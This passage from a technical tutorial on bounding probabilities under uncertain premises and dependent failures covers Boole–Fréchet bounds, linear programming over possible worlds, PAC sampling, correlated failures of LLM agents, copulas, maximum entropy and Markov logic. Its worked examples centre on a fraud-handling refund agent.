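1. The agent flags 98% of them, which leaves 9,800.
2. It escalates 97% of those, which leaves 9,506.
3. It withholds unapproved payment from 99% of those, or about 9,411.

The agent therefore makes no unapproved payment on at least 94.1% of the fraudulent requests, since 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.99 = 0.941. The true share may be higher, because the agent may also withhold payment on some frauds that it did not flag or escalate. The calculation does not assume that the steps are independent, because each rate already takes the earlier steps into account. If frauds that are hard to flag are also hard to escalate, the measured 97% already reflects this.

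This result resembles the earlier 94%, but if a fifth of all requests are fraudulent, the earlier bound allows fraudulent payments in up to 6% of all requests, while the product allows them in up to 1.2%.

If testers can run fraudulent requests through the whole agent, they can count the payments and do not need the product. The product is useful when they test the steps separately, for example because they have many past cases for flagging but few for payment. The requests in the third test must then resemble frauds that the agent has flagged and escalated. Testing on ordinary escalated requests would reintroduce the problem in the table.

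### Boole–Fréchet bounds

The uncertainty-sum rule gives only a lower limit on how often a conclusion holds. The *Boole–Fréchet bounds*, which George Boole used and Maurice Fréchet later derived explicitly, give the full range for "and" and "or" when we know only the separate probabilities:

- P(A and B) lies between max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) and min(P(A), P(B)).
- P(A or B) lies between max(P(A), P(B)) and min(1, P(A) + P(B)).

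The upper limit for "and" holds because A and B cannot occur together more often than either one occurs. The lower limit comes from applying the uncertainty-sum rule to the conclusion "A and B". The limits for "or" follow from the equation P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

The first and third refund premises have exception rates of 2% and 1%, so both can fail together in 0% to 1% of requests, and at least one of them fails in 2% to 3%. The second premise has an exception rate of 3% and never fails together with either of the others, so at least one of the three premises fails in 5% to 6% of requests. Measuring how often the first and third fail together would reduce this range to a single figure.

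The rate of fraudulent payments has a wider range, from 0% to 6%, because an exception to a premise need not be a fraudulent payment. The agent might overlook a fraud but not pay it, or pay an honest escalated request too early.

### Linear programmes over possible worlds

Applying these bounds repeatedly can give ranges that are too wide, because each step discards information about how its terms are connected to the rest. A more general method keeps all the connections. It lists every combination of true and false for the terms, called *possible worlds*. Each world gets an unknown weight, which is the share of cases that match it. Every premise becomes a linear equation in these weights.

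Suppose A has probability 0.6 and "if A then B", as a material conditional, has probability 0.8. The possible worlds are:

- A and B are both true, with weight w₁
- A is true and B is false, with weight w₂
- A is false and B is true, with weight w₃
- A and B are both false, with weight w₄

The weights add up to 1. The first premise gives w₁ + w₂ = 0.6. The second is false only in the world with weight w₂, so w₂ = 0.2 and w₁ = 0.4. The remaining 0.4 is split between w₃ and w₄, but the premises do not determine how. B is true in the worlds with weights w₁ and w₃, so its probability lies between 0.4 and 0.8. Choosing one value in this range requires a further principle, such as maximum entropy.

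If 0.8 were instead the conditional probability of B given A, w₁ would be 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and the probability of B would lie between 0.48 and 0.88.

Boole posed the general problem in 1854. Theodore Hailperin showed in 1965 that linear programming solves it, and Nils Nilsson's 1986 version led to much research in artificial intelligence. The programme minimises and then maximises the total weight of the worlds in which the conclusion is true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the method gives the best possible limits and also works when we know only a range for each premise.

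The refund agent has four terms and therefore 16 worlds. Given only the three exception rates, the programme puts "not both f and p" between 94% and 100%. It can also use information that the uncertainty-sum rule cannot. Suppose an audit finds that 2% of all requests are honest, flagged and not escalated. Since "if d then e" fails for 3% of requests, at most 1% of requests are frauds that were flagged and not escalated. Fraudulent payments then make up at most 2% + 1% + 1% = 4% of requests.

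The programme also detects impossible figures. If someone enters a fraud share of 1% and an exception rate of exactly 2% for "if f then d", no set of weights satisfies both.

An argument with more premises can have a wider range than a shorter one, even though adding a constraint to the programme can never widen the range. Wallmann and Kleiter study this effect in *Degradation in Probability Logic*. For example, if A has probability 0.9 and B has probability 0.9 given A, then the probability of B lies between 0.81 and 0.91. If B instead has probability 0.9 given two conditions together, each with probability 0.9, its probability lies between 0.72 and 0.92. The second condition is another requirement that may fail, not extra evidence for B.

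### The cost of an exact answer

*Probabilistic satisfiability* is the problem of deciding whether any probability distribution gives every formula in a list its stated probability. The linear programme has one weight for each world, and n terms give 2ⁿ worlds, so it soon becomes too large to write out. Carroll's puzzle about the friends in London has 52 terms and would need about 4.5 quadrillion weights.

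The problem is NP-complete, like ordinary satisfiability. It is at least as hard because giving every formula a probability of 1 turns it into an ordinary satisfiability problem. It is no harder in this sense because a short list of worlds and their weights is always enough to prove that a solution exists. If a linear programme with m premises and the requirement that the weights add up to 1 has a solution, it has one with at most m + 1 non-zero weights. The worst case for the refund agent uses four worlds for three premises, and the London puzzle would need at most 51 worlds for its 50 premises.

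Finding those worlds can still take too long to be practical. Solvers therefore often start with a few worlds and use a search similar to SAT solving to add others that might improve the answer. The uncertainty-sum rule takes almost no computation by comparison, and it gives the same lower limit when every premise is essential and we know only the rates.

### Reasoning from sampled cases

So far we have taken the exception rates as given, but in practice a shop estimates them from samples. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced *PAC ("probably approximately correct") semantics* for reasoning from premises that hold in most cases of an unknown distribution. A conclusion is approximately correct if its exception rate is at most a small ε. We can say only that it is probably approximately correct, because the sample may be unrepresentative by chance.

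The simplest procedure estimates each premise separately and adds the rates, but then the sampling errors add up too. Another procedure reasons about each sampled request individually:

1. Fill in everything the records show about the request.
2. Check whether the conclusion follows from these facts and any exact rules.
3. Count the share of requests for which it does.

Suppose the shop has an exact rule that a request is honest if the warehouse has received the returned goods. It samples 15,000 requests without knowing which are fraudulent. In 12,000 of them, the agent made no unapproved payment, so the conclusion "not both f and p" is true. In another 2,700, the agent paid without approval but the warehouse has the goods, so the conclusion follows from the rule. The conclusion therefore follows in 14,700 requests, or 98%, and the other 300 remain undecided.

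Hoeffding's inequality gives the margin of error. If m independent requests come from the same distribution, then with probability at least 1 − δ the sampled share exceeds the true one by no more than γ, provided that

m ≥ ln(1/δ) / (2γ²)

For a margin of one percentage point and a confidence of 95%, m is about 15,000. The shop can therefore say with 95% confidence that the conclusion holds in at least 97% of all requests. The required sample size does not depend on how many rules the reasoning uses. Estimating the three refund premises separately, with margins that add up to one percentage point, would take about 184,000 requests.

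Conversely, if the conclusion follows from the facts visible in the records for a share q of all requests, then with the same confidence it will follow for a share of at least q − γ in a sample of this size. The procedure does not count requests where the conclusion is true but does not follow from those facts.

Researchers call this *implicit learning* because the procedure uses regularities in the data without stating them as premises. Nobody had to formulate or test the statement "most unapproved payments are for returned goods". Brendan Juba developed this approach in 2013. His method covers statements with a fixed list of true-or-false terms.

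### Extending the method to relations

Some of the shop's knowledge concerns several requests, for example that two requests from the same bank account have the same owner. *Lifted Relational Probabilistic Inference via Implicit Learning* (Ge, Juba and colleagues, 2026) extends implicit learning to such relations. Its method combines incomplete observations with limits on averages and rules that hold in every case.

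A drug trial illustrates the method. A rule stops any drug that shrinks tumours in 80% or fewer of the treated subjects, and a faulty scanner hides one result in five. The method calculates a lower and an upper value for each hidden result. In 1,000 samples for one drug, the average share of subjects who both received the drug and had their tumours shrink is between 0.25 and 0.45, or at most 0.5 after allowing for sampling error. At least 0.9 of the subjects received the drug, so to pass, this share would have to exceed 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Since 0.5 is below 0.72, the drug fails whatever the hidden results were.

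To prove a conclusion, the program adds its negation to the premises and looks for a contradiction. It writes every premise as an expression that cannot be negative, then tries to multiply these expressions by squares so that the products add up to −1. Non-negative quantities cannot have a negative sum, so success shows that no distribution satisfies both the premises and the negation. The program limits the degree of the expressions to keep the search manageable, so it may miss contradictions that appear only at a higher degree.

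The domain can contain infinitely many objects. Unnamed objects are interchangeable, so if no rule mentions more than k objects at once, the named objects and k unnamed ones are enough to consider. However, the averages must follow the same objects through every sample. Ge and colleagues point out that someone who looked at whichever ticket had won after each lottery draw would greatly overestimate a ticket's chance of winning.

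They prove that the program is unlikely to report a contradiction when the premises are true, and that it probably finds a contradiction if a sufficiently simple one follows from the premises and from facts that the samples nearly always reveal. For a fixed degree and k, the running time grows polynomially with the length of the premises.

The sample size in these theorems is much less practical because it contains the factor (n + d)ⁿ⁻¹, where n is the number of individual facts and d is the degree. For ten facts and degree 2, this factor is about five billion. The stated size is probably far larger than necessary, because the proof applies Hoeffding's inequality to each average separately, which should require a sample that grows only with the logarithm of the number of averages. Ge and colleagues report no experiments and do not claim that the method works at a large scale.

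### A proof for one region and tests elsewhere

A verifier can sometimes prove a property for part of the input range, which leaves only the rest to testing. Suppose a small network decides whether to pay refunds, and a verifier proves that it never pays a refund of 50 euros or more without approval. "Not both f and p" then has no exceptions among requests for refunds of that size, and the shop relies on tests only for smaller ones.

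The two results combine as follows. If w is the share of requests in the proved region and r is the exception rate outside it, the overall exception rate is (1 − w) × r. The shop has to estimate both numbers:

1. It draws 10,000 requests at random, of which 6,140 are for at least 50 euros. By Hoeffding's inequality, w is at least 60% with 97.5% confidence.
2. It investigates 1,000 requests for smaller amounts and finds that the agent paid 20 frauds without approval. With 97.5% confidence, r is at most 2% + 4.3% = 6.3%.

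Each estimate has at most a 2.5% chance of being wrong, so with 95% confidence fraudulent payments make up at most 0.4 × 6.3%, or about 2.5%, of all requests. Without the proof, 1,000 tests spread over all requests would find about eight fraudulent payments and give a limit of 4.7%. Step 1 takes little work because the shop only has to look at the amount, while step 2 requires investigating each request.

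Walker and Lomuscio (2024), in *Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results*, propose combining proofs with tests in this way. They draw the tests from all inputs, not just those outside the region, and estimate the region's share of inputs by sampling. They calculate that with 100 tests and an observed error rate of 5%, a proof covering 21% of cases halves the margin of error. This figure should be treated with caution because in one step of the derivation they compare the error rate over all inputs with the average error of the tests outside the region. The calculation above avoids that step by keeping the two groups separate. The paper is theoretical, and they leave applying the method to real networks for future work.

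A proof that covers a large part of the input range may cover few actual requests. New images, for instance, seldom fall inside the neighbourhoods for which a verifier has proved local robustness. The share w can also change. If customers send more small requests and w falls to 30%, the proof remains correct, but the limit on fraudulent payments rises from 2.5% to 4.4%, even if the agent handles small requests as before.

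## When failures are statistically dependent

The three refund premises fail in 2%, 3% and 1% of all requests. These failures cannot be independent, because the second premise never fails on the same request as the first or the third. If they were independent, all three premises would hold in 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.99, or 94.11%, of requests.

Only the first and third premises can fail on the same request. All three premises hold in 94% to 95% of requests, depending on how often those two fail together. If the first and third premises fail independently of each other, all three hold in 94.02% of requests. Multiplying the three premises' probabilities gives a slightly higher figure, 94.11%, because it assumes that the second premise's failures sometimes overlap with the others, which would leave fewer requests affected.

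The wording of the premises reveals which failures exclude each other, but only the agent's behaviour shows how often the others coincide.

### The direction of the error

Suppose the shop has two reviewers check every refund for fraud, and each misses 10% of the frauds. If their misses are independent, 1% of the frauds get past both reviewers. If we don't assume independence, that share can be anywhere from 0% to 10%, by the Boole–Fréchet bounds.

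*Correlation* measures where the true figure lies in this range. It starts from the *covariance*, P(A and B) − P(A)P(B), and divides it by √(P(A)(1 − P(A))P(B)(1 − P(B))), so that the result is never above 1. For the two reviewers the divisor is 0.09, which gives

P(both miss) = 0.01 + 0.09 × correlation

| Correlation | Both reviewers miss | Both reviewers are right |
|---|---|---|
| −0.11 | 0% | 80% |
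| 0 | 1% | 81% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 85.5% |
| 0.9 | 9.1% | 89.1% |
| 1 | 10% | 90% |

The same correlation can be harmful or helpful, depending on how the parts work together. If the reviewers are redundant, a fraud gets through only when both miss it. At a correlation of 0.9, the second reviewer lowers the miss rate only from 10% to 9.1%, whereas assuming independence would give 1%. If the two parts are steps that must both succeed, the last column applies. The true success rate is 89.1%, and assuming independence underestimates it at 81%.

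A common cause can produce such a correlation even if the reviewers never communicate. Suppose both miss every fraud written in a certain language, which accounts for 8% of frauds, and each independently misses about 2.2% of the rest. Each then misses 10% of all frauds, and they miss 8.04% in common, which gives a correlation of 0.78. The misses are independent within that language and within the remaining frauds, so the whole correlation comes from mixing the two groups.

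### Two agents that share a model

Two copies of one language model are likely to find the same requests difficult. Three independent researchers, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, measured this in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, a preprint from August 2026. In each of the main experiment's 18,000 tasks, one agent handed its work to a second. The tasks came from retail and finance, and included applying a refund policy and screening names against a watchlist. Each agent had a contract, and failed if it broke any of the contract's strict conditions. Ordinary code rather than a language model judged whether an agent had failed.

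The first agent always ran Mistral Small, which has 24 billion parameters. The second ran another copy of Mistral Small, the smaller Ministral 8B from the same vendor, or Google's Gemma 3 12B. Each of these three pairings was tested on 6,000 tasks.

| Result | Same model | Same vendor | Different vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents failed | 2,177 | 2,289 | 1,987 |
| Only the first failed | 189 | 66 | 289 |
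| Only the second failed | 52 | 757 | 225 |
| Neither failed | 3,582 | 2,888 | 3,499 |
| Joint failures expected under independence | 879 | 1,196 | 839 |
| Joint failures as a share of tasks with any failure | 90.0% | 73.6% | 79.4% |
| Odds ratio | 784 | 131 | 107 |

At least one of the two Mistral Small agents failed in 2,418 tasks, and both failed in 90.0% of these. If they had failed independently at the same rates, both would have failed in about 24% of the tasks where at least one did.

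The *odds ratio* is the second agent's odds of failing after the first has failed, divided by its odds of failing after the first has succeeded. A ratio of 1 would mean independence. For the same-model pair, the odds are 2,177 to 189 after a failure and 52 to 3,582 after a success, so the ratio is about 790, or 784 after a standard correction for small counts.

Bhardwaj and colleagues predicted that dependence would be strongest between agents using the same model, weaker between those using different models from the same vendor, and weakest between those using models from different vendors. The first part of the prediction held. Sharing a model produced significantly stronger dependence than either alternative in the main experiment and in two smaller ones, one with two agents working in parallel and one with three agents voting.

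The second part did not hold. In the main experiment, the difference between the odds ratios of 131 and 107 was within sampling error. The share of joint failures even differed in the opposite direction, because Ministral, a weaker model, failed alone on 757 tasks, which lowered its share. In the parallel experiment, the odds ratio was significantly higher for the same vendor, but the share of joint failures did not clearly differ. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore report no reliable effect of vendor once the models differ. They tested only one replacement model of each kind, which is too few to support a general rule about vendors.

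Even the agents from different vendors failed together more than twice as often as they would if their failures were independent, possibly because some tasks are hard for any model of this size. If so, changing the model would help a shop less than the odds ratios suggest. In the main experiment, both agents failed in 36.3% of tasks when both were copies of Mistral Small. Replacing the second copy with Gemma lowered this to 33.1%, but replacing it with Ministral, a weaker model, raised it to 38.2%.

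Majority voting also reduces errors less than it would if failures were independent. Bhardwaj and colleagues consider a majority vote among three copies of a model that each succeed in 61% of tasks. If the copies failed independently, the majority would be wrong in 33.8% of tasks. A distribution that fits the measured dependence between pairs gives about 37%, only slightly below the 39% failure rate of a single copy.

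### How far the results reach

In the main experiment, a bad handoff could have made the second agent fail even if the two agents shared no weakness. This cannot be the whole explanation, because agents in the other two experiments also failed together even though they did not see each other's work. In the voting experiment, two of the three agents ran Mistral Small throughout. The dependence between these two did not change significantly when the third agent's model changed, so drifting conditions are unlikely to have caused the differences.

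Both replacement models also differed from Mistral Small in how well they did the tasks, so the experiment does not separate the effect of a model's identity from that of its ability. A cleaner test would compare different models with equal failure rates. All runs were on a single day, and most used medium-sized models. In one additional test, where the first agent ran the stronger Grok 4.5, both agents failed in 33 of 1,901 tasks. Two would be expected if the failures were independent, but this test also involved a handoff.

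The researchers recorded their predictions and main measure in advance, though only in their own code repository. They disclose that they chose to emphasise the odds ratio after seeing the results. One of them is affiliated with Qualixar, which develops the software under evaluation, so a replication by others would be valuable.

The independent studies that Bhardwaj and colleagues cite support the general finding but provide less evidence about language models. McDonnell and colleagues (2026) found that classifiers made joint errors 3.53 times as often as independence predicts, but they tested older kinds of classifier on network intrusions and hospital readmissions. Huang and colleagues (2026) observed shared blind spots among agents that run the same language model, but did not measure how often the agents fail together.

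### A lower limit from measured joint successes

We can measure some joint success rates and use them to bound the others. Bhardwaj and colleagues work through a three-stage system in which each stage succeeds in 60% of cases and each pair of stages succeeds together in 46.5%. We want to know how often all three succeed.

The first stage succeeds in 60% of all cases, and the first and second both succeed in 46.5%, so the second fails after the first succeeds in 13.5%. The same figures hold for the third stage. If these failures never overlap, they cover 27% of all cases, so all three stages succeed in at least 33%. They succeed in at most 46.5%, because three stages cannot all succeed more often than two of them do.

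The individual success rates alone would allow a joint success rate anywhere from 0% to 60%, and multiplying them gives 21.6%, which is below the true minimum. But the product can also be too high, even when every pair of stages is positively correlated. If three stages each succeed in 50% of cases and each pair succeeds together in 26%, all three may succeed together in only 2%, although the product is 12.5%.

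For larger systems, the calculation is a linear programme over possible worlds, like the one for premises with exceptions. Each world is a pattern of successes and failures across the stages. The programme finds the smallest weight that the world in which every stage succeeds can have, given the measured shares. This minimum is the highest lower limit that the measurements support, because some distribution matches them all and reaches it.

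The measured shares also contain sampling error. To allow for this, Bhardwaj and colleagues replace each share with an interval:

1. They divide the permitted 5% chance of error equally among the shares. With ten shares, each interval may miss the true value with a probability of at most 0.5%.
2. They let the programme choose any values within these intervals, which together form a box.
3. They report the smallest success rate that the programme finds.

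The box contains all the true shares with at least 95% probability. When it does, the true distribution is among those the programme searches over, so the smallest rate cannot exceed the true one. The argument requires the tasks to be independent draws from the same population, but the stages may depend on one another in any way.

They applied the method to four copies of Mistral Small on 717 tasks.

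| Shares used | Range without sampling error | Guaranteed lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 single stages and 6 pairs | 50.8% to 55.7% | 24.55% |
| The same 10 and 4 triples | 52.7% to 53.4% | 41.16% |

The triples raise the guaranteed limit by more than 16 points, although without sampling error they would raise the lower limit by only two. This is because sampling errors add up, much as tolerances do. One lower limit from pairs adds the shares for stages 1 and 2, 1 and 3, and 1 and 4, then subtracts twice the share for stage 1. If each share could be off by up to 5 points, the result could be off by up to 25. With triples, we can add the shares for stages 1, 2 and 3 and for stages 1, 2 and 4, then subtract the share for stages 1 and 2, so the result is off by at most 15 points.

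In this experiment all four copies worked on the same tasks, and all four succeeded on the same 53.3% of them. Counting these successes directly gives a lower limit of about 50%, which is higher than either result from the programme. The programme is useful when nobody has tested the whole system together, for instance when each test covers at most three stages.

The programme lists every world, so it is practical only for small systems. The result also applies only to the tasks and model versions tested, so a shop that upgrades its model has to measure again.

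### Checking results as they arrive

The assumption that tasks are independent can also fail. Bhardwaj and colleagues found little dependence between consecutive tasks. When they allowed for more dependence than they had measured, the limit fell from 41.2% to 38.5%.

An ordinary confidence interval is valid for a sample size chosen in advance. It can mislead a team that checks the results after every task and stops as soon as they seem good enough, because the team is more likely to stop during a lucky streak. Bhardwaj and colleagues avoid this problem with a betting score. Suppose the team wants evidence that the whole system succeeds in more than 80% of tasks. The score starts at 1, each success multiplies it by 1.125, and each failure multiplies it by 0.5. The team declares the target met if the score ever reaches 20.

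If the true rate is exactly 80%, the average multiplier is 0.8 × 1.125 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1, so the score does not grow on average. The probability that it ever reaches 20 is therefore at most 1 in 20, however often the team checks. The score reached 20 in 4.7% of 8,000 simulated runs at a true rate of 80%. A system that never fails would reach 20 after 26 successes.

The agents may depend on one another in any way, because the score uses only the final outcome of each task. The tasks may also be dependent, as long as the chance of the next success never exceeds 80% in a system that misses the target. For example, a system that succeeds on every task for a month and then fails on every task for a month violates this condition, and the team could declare success during the good month.

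### Copulas and the risk of fitting one

For quantities such as measurement errors, we need to describe dependence across a whole range of values. A *copula* does this separately from the distributions of the individual quantities. We first convert each value to its position in its own distribution, so a value at the 90th percentile has position 0.9. The copula C(u, v) is the probability that the first quantity's position is at most u and the second's is at most v.

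The copula C(u, v) is uv if the two quantities are independent, the smaller of u and v if they always rise together, and the larger of u + v − 1 and zero if one always rises as the other falls. The probability that both quantities are in their top 10% is C(0.9, 0.9) − 0.8. This is 1%, 10% and 0% respectively for the three copulas, as it was for the two reviewers.

Engineers often choose a family of copulas and fit it to data. For several stages, a common choice is the one-factor Gaussian copula. It gives each stage a hidden score with a shared part and a separate part, and the stage succeeds if its score passes a threshold. In the three-stage example, this model can reproduce the success rate of 60% and the pair rate of 46.5% exactly. It then implies that all three stages succeed in 39.2% of cases.

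But the programme showed that the true figure could be as low as 33.0%. Here is a distribution with that figure and the same rates for single stages and pairs:

- All three stages succeed in 33.0% of cases.
- Exactly two succeed in 40.4%, divided equally among the three pairs.
- None succeeds in 26.5%.

No amount of data on single stages and pairs can distinguish this distribution from the fitted model. More data only narrow the uncertainty around the estimate of 39.2%. The lower confidence limit moves closer to 39.2% and, with enough data, is almost always above the true value of 33.0%.

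Bhardwaj and colleagues simulated this with 200 samples of each size. The fitted model's 95% lower limit was valid, meaning at or below the true rate, in 36% of samples with 250 tasks but only 1% of those with 2,000. When they instead drew the data from a Gaussian copula, which made the model correct, its limit was valid in 94% to 96% of samples. The programme's limit was valid in every sample in both tests.

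The distribution in the first test is deliberately as bad for the fitted model as the measured rates allow, so real systems may deviate less. A model that errs in the other direction gives a limit that is too low but still valid. Measuring how often all three stages succeed would expose the error, but it would also make the model unnecessary.

### Probability boxes

Even the distribution of a single quantity may be uncertain. A *probability box* gives upper and lower limits for the probability that the quantity is at most any given value. *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (Iskandar, 2026) describes how to combine such boxes when the dependence between the quantities is also uncertain. The method divides each distribution into slices, calculates the range of results for every combination of slices, and then assigns probabilities to the combinations.

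We can apply it to the car's distance estimate, which has a camera error of at most 2 metres and a filter error of at most 0.5 metres. Suppose the camera error is at most 1 metre in 90% of images and between 1 and 2 metres in the rest. Suppose also that the filter error is at most 0.2 metres in 90% of images and between 0.2 and 0.5 metres in the rest.

| Camera error | Filter error | Largest total error | Share if independent | Share if dependence is unknown |
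|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | 1.2 m | 81% | 80% to 90% |
| Small | Large | 1.5 m | 9% | 0% to 10% |
| Large | Small | 2.2 m | 9% | 0% to 10% |
| Large | Large | 2.5 m | 1% | 0% to 10% |

The ranges in the last column are linked, because each error must still be large in exactly 10% of images. With more slices, a linear programme finds the lowest and highest probability of any result. The total error exceeds 2.2 metres in at most 1% of images if the errors are independent, but possibly in 10% if fog or darkness causes both. The largest possible total error is 2.5 metres in both cases.

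If the dependence is well understood, a copula determines the shares. Often it is only partly understood, and an *imprecise copula* can be used instead. This is a pair of functions, one lower and one upper, that bound the true copula. For example, if tests show that both errors are large in 1% to 5% of images, C(0.9, 0.9) lies between 0.81 and 0.85, and the total error exceeds 2.2 metres in at most 5% of images.

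### From uncertain inputs to a network's output

Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Propagation of interval belief structures and imprecise copulas for neural network verification*, carry such information through a neural network. Their method has four steps for each layer:

1. Divide the range of each input into intervals, and give every interval a lowest and highest probability.
2. For each combination of intervals, calculate the range of every weighted sum by interval arithmetic, and use the imprecise copula to bound the combination's probability.
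3. Apply the units' functions to these ranges. For ReLU units, merge all the intervals that may produce an output of zero.
4. Record which combinations lead to which outputs, and use this to calculate an imprecise copula for the next layer.

In the second step, the probability of a combination of two intervals is the sum of two copula values minus the sum of two others. To find its lowest value, the method uses the lower function for the added terms and the upper function for the subtracted terms. It does the reverse to find the highest value.

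The fourth step is necessary because two units in the network that receive the same inputs will usually have dependent outputs, even if the inputs are independent of each other. The final result is a lower and an upper limit on the probability that the output meets a safety requirement, which hold for every input distribution that fits the original information.

The amount of computation grows exponentially. Ten inputs with ten intervals each give ten billion combinations, and each layer multiplies the number of intervals. The limits may also be wide, because merging intervals loses information. Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues have not yet implemented the method or tried it on benchmark networks.

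More precise results are possible if we know the joint distribution of the inputs. *Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks* (Kofnov, Kapla et al., 2025) divides the inputs of a ReLU network into regions where its output is linear. To bound the output distribution, it approximates the input density with polynomials from above and below and integrates these over each region. Finer approximations bring the bounds as close to the true output distribution as desired.

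The tests used small networks and standard datasets, including one of iris flower measurements. In some places, estimates from large random samples fell outside the guaranteed limits, so a simulation can mislead even when its input distribution is correct. But the limits cover only errors in the calculation, so if an engineer assumes that camera and filter errors are independent when fog disrupts both, the true probability can lie outside the limits.

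### Independence statements that hold approximately

Independence can itself be a premise. Suppose the shop's two reviewers are language models, and it believes two statements:

- The first reviewer's misses are independent of the request's language.
- Among requests in any one language, the two reviewers' misses are independent.

Together, these statements entail that the two reviewers' misses are independent overall. In practice, each statement will hold only approximately, so we need to know how dependent the misses could then be.

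*Integrity Constraints Revisited* (Kenig and Suciu, 2018) measures dependence by *mutual information*. Let A and C indicate whether the first and second reviewers miss a fraud, and let B be the fraud's language. The mutual information I(A;C) is the average of log₂[P(a and c) / (P(a)P(c))] over all cases, where a and c are the values that A and C take. It is the average number of bits of information that one value gives about the other, and it is zero exactly when A and C are independent. I(A;C | B) measures the dependence that remains once we know B.

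What B and C together reveal about A does not depend on the order in which we learn them. This gives an equation called the *chain rule*:

I(A;B) + I(A;C | B) = I(A;C) + I(A;B | C)

No term can be negative, so I(A;C) is at most I(A;B) + I(A;C | B). The conclusion's dependence is therefore at most the sum of the premises' dependences, much as a conclusion's exception rate is at most the sum of its premises' exception rates.

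In the earlier example with the difficult language, the second premise holds exactly but the first is badly wrong. There I(A;B) is 0.33 bits, so the rule limits the dependence between the reviewers to 0.33 bits, and the actual value is 0.26 bits.

Even a few hundredths of a bit of dependence can matter. If each premise is off by at most 0.01 bits, the reviewers' dependence is at most 0.02 bits. Two reviewers who each miss 10% of frauds could then both miss the same fraud up to about 2.7% of the time, nearly three times the 1% expected if they were independent.

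Not every inference about independence has such a simple limit. Kenig and Suciu ask whether the dependence in the conclusion is at most a fixed factor λ times the sum for the premises. They show that a factor of n²/4 is always enough for n variables (4 for four variables) under a condition on the premises. Each premise must either be an independence statement that mentions every variable in the data or state that some variables determine others, as an order number determines the customer. If the conclusion also states that some variables determine others, a factor of 1 is enough.

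For other independence statements, there may be no such factor. Kenig and Suciu prove that none exists for at least one valid inference, so nearly exact premises do not guarantee a proportionally small error in the conclusion. They also show that every such inference satisfies a weaker bound, which adds a small error term to the factor times the premises' error. This term can be made as small as we like, but shrinking it increases the factor.

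Inferences are safer from a causal diagram, which has an arrow from each cause to its effects, for instance from the request's language to each reviewer's misses. A standard procedure called *d-separation* derives independence statements from the diagram. *Approximate Implication for Probabilistic Graphical Models* (2023) proves that a factor of 1 is enough for all of these statements. *Approximate Implication with d-Separation* (2021) had already proved this for inferences from the basic list of independence statements that defines a diagram.

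The 2023 paper also identifies a rule to avoid, the *intersection axiom*. Suppose X is independent of Y once we know W, and independent of W once we know Y. If every combination of values has a positive probability, then by this rule X is independent of Y and W together.

A shop could easily misuse this rule if it has two programs that detect the language of each request and almost always agree. Once we know one program's label, the other's adds almost no information about whether a reviewer will miss a fraud, so both premises hold almost exactly. Applying the rule would then suggest that the misses have nothing to do with language, but the reviewer might miss nearly every fraud in one language. Closer agreement between the programs brings the premises nearer to the truth without making the conclusion any less wrong.

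## Maximum entropy and weighted rules

The premises "A has probability 0.6" and "if A then B has probability 0.8" leave the probability of B anywhere between 0.4 and 0.8. Someone who needs a single figure can add a principle that selects one distribution from those that fit the premises. The best known such principle is the *principle of maximum entropy*.

### Choosing one distribution

The *entropy* of a distribution over possible worlds is

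H = −Σ P(w) ln P(w)

where the sum covers every world w. Entropy is zero if one world has all the probability, and highest if all worlds are equally probable. Rückschloß and Weitkämper (2026), in *How Rules Represent Causal Knowledge*, give the usual argument for maximising it. Claude Shannon introduced entropy as a measure of missing information, and someone who knows only a few probabilities should add as little information to them as possible. For a die about which we know nothing, the principle gives each face a probability of one sixth.

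In the example, the premises leave open only how a probability of 0.4 is divided between the two worlds where A is false. The entropy is 1.05 if one world has all of it, and reaches its maximum of 1.33 if each has 0.2. At that maximum, the probability of B is 0.6, the sum of 0.4 for the world where A and B are both true and 0.2 for the world where only B is true.

This figure depends on the assumption that B is true in exactly half of the cases where A is false. Neither premise gives any information about B in those cases.

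The half also depends on the choice of terms. Suppose someone describes the same situation with the terms C and D, where B means "C or D". A is now false in four worlds, and B is true in three of them. Maximum entropy therefore gives B a probability of 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. The range is still 0.4 to 0.8, because the new terms add no information.

For the refund agent, the exception rates of 2%, 3% and 1% allow fraudulent payments in 0% to 6% of all requests. Maximum entropy over the 16 worlds gives an estimate of 1.75%. In the same distribution, 23% of all requests are fraudulent, although no premise specifies how common fraud is. If the shop adds the premise that 5% of requests are fraudulent, the estimate falls to 0.9%, but the range only narrows to 0% to 5%.

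Even a fact about something that nobody has observed can change the estimate. Suppose the shop starts with no information about fraud, so the maximum entropy estimate is that half of all requests are fraudulent. The shop then learns that 90% of fraudulent requests and 50% of honest ones arrive at night, but does not check when any request arrived. The estimate falls to 41%, because honest requests arrive at less predictable times and a larger share of them raises the entropy.

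Rückschloß and Weitkämper regard such shifts as a defect, since an unobserved effect should not change beliefs about its cause. Their example of clouds, rain and a wet road cannot show the problem, because its premises already determine the probabilities of clouds and rain. They describe a remedy from the philosopher Jon Williamson, which is to maximise entropy for causes first and then for their effects. To use it, the shop needs to know which events cause which. The method then keeps the share of fraudulent requests at one half, which is still a guess.

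### Markov logic

*Markov logic*, which Matthew Richardson and Pedro Domingos introduced in 2006, attaches a number called a *weight* to each rule. A world's probability is proportional to the exponential of the summed weights of the rules that it satisfies:

P(w) = exp(sum of the weights of the rules true in w) / Z

Z is the sum of these exponentials over all worlds, so the probabilities add up to 1. A world that breaks a rule becomes less probable but remains possible, unless the rule has infinite weight.

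If the rules "A" and "if A then B" each have weight ln 2 (about 0.69), then each rule that a world satisfies doubles that world's score.

| World | Rules satisfied | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | both | 4 | 0.4 |
| A, not B | A | 2 | 0.2 |
| B, not A | if A then B | 2 | 0.2 |
| Neither | if A then B | 2 | 0.2 |

This is the maximum-entropy distribution from before. Whenever the premises leave every world possible, the maximum-entropy distribution has this form for some set of weights. The weights for the three refund premises are about 3.3, 3.2 and 4.0.

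A weight is not the probability of its rule. The two rules above have the same weight, but "A" has a probability of 0.6 and "if A then B" has a probability of 0.8. Adding or removing a rule also changes the probabilities. In the next table, every rule has weight ln 2. The third rule in the last row, "if not B then not A", is equivalent to "if A then B".

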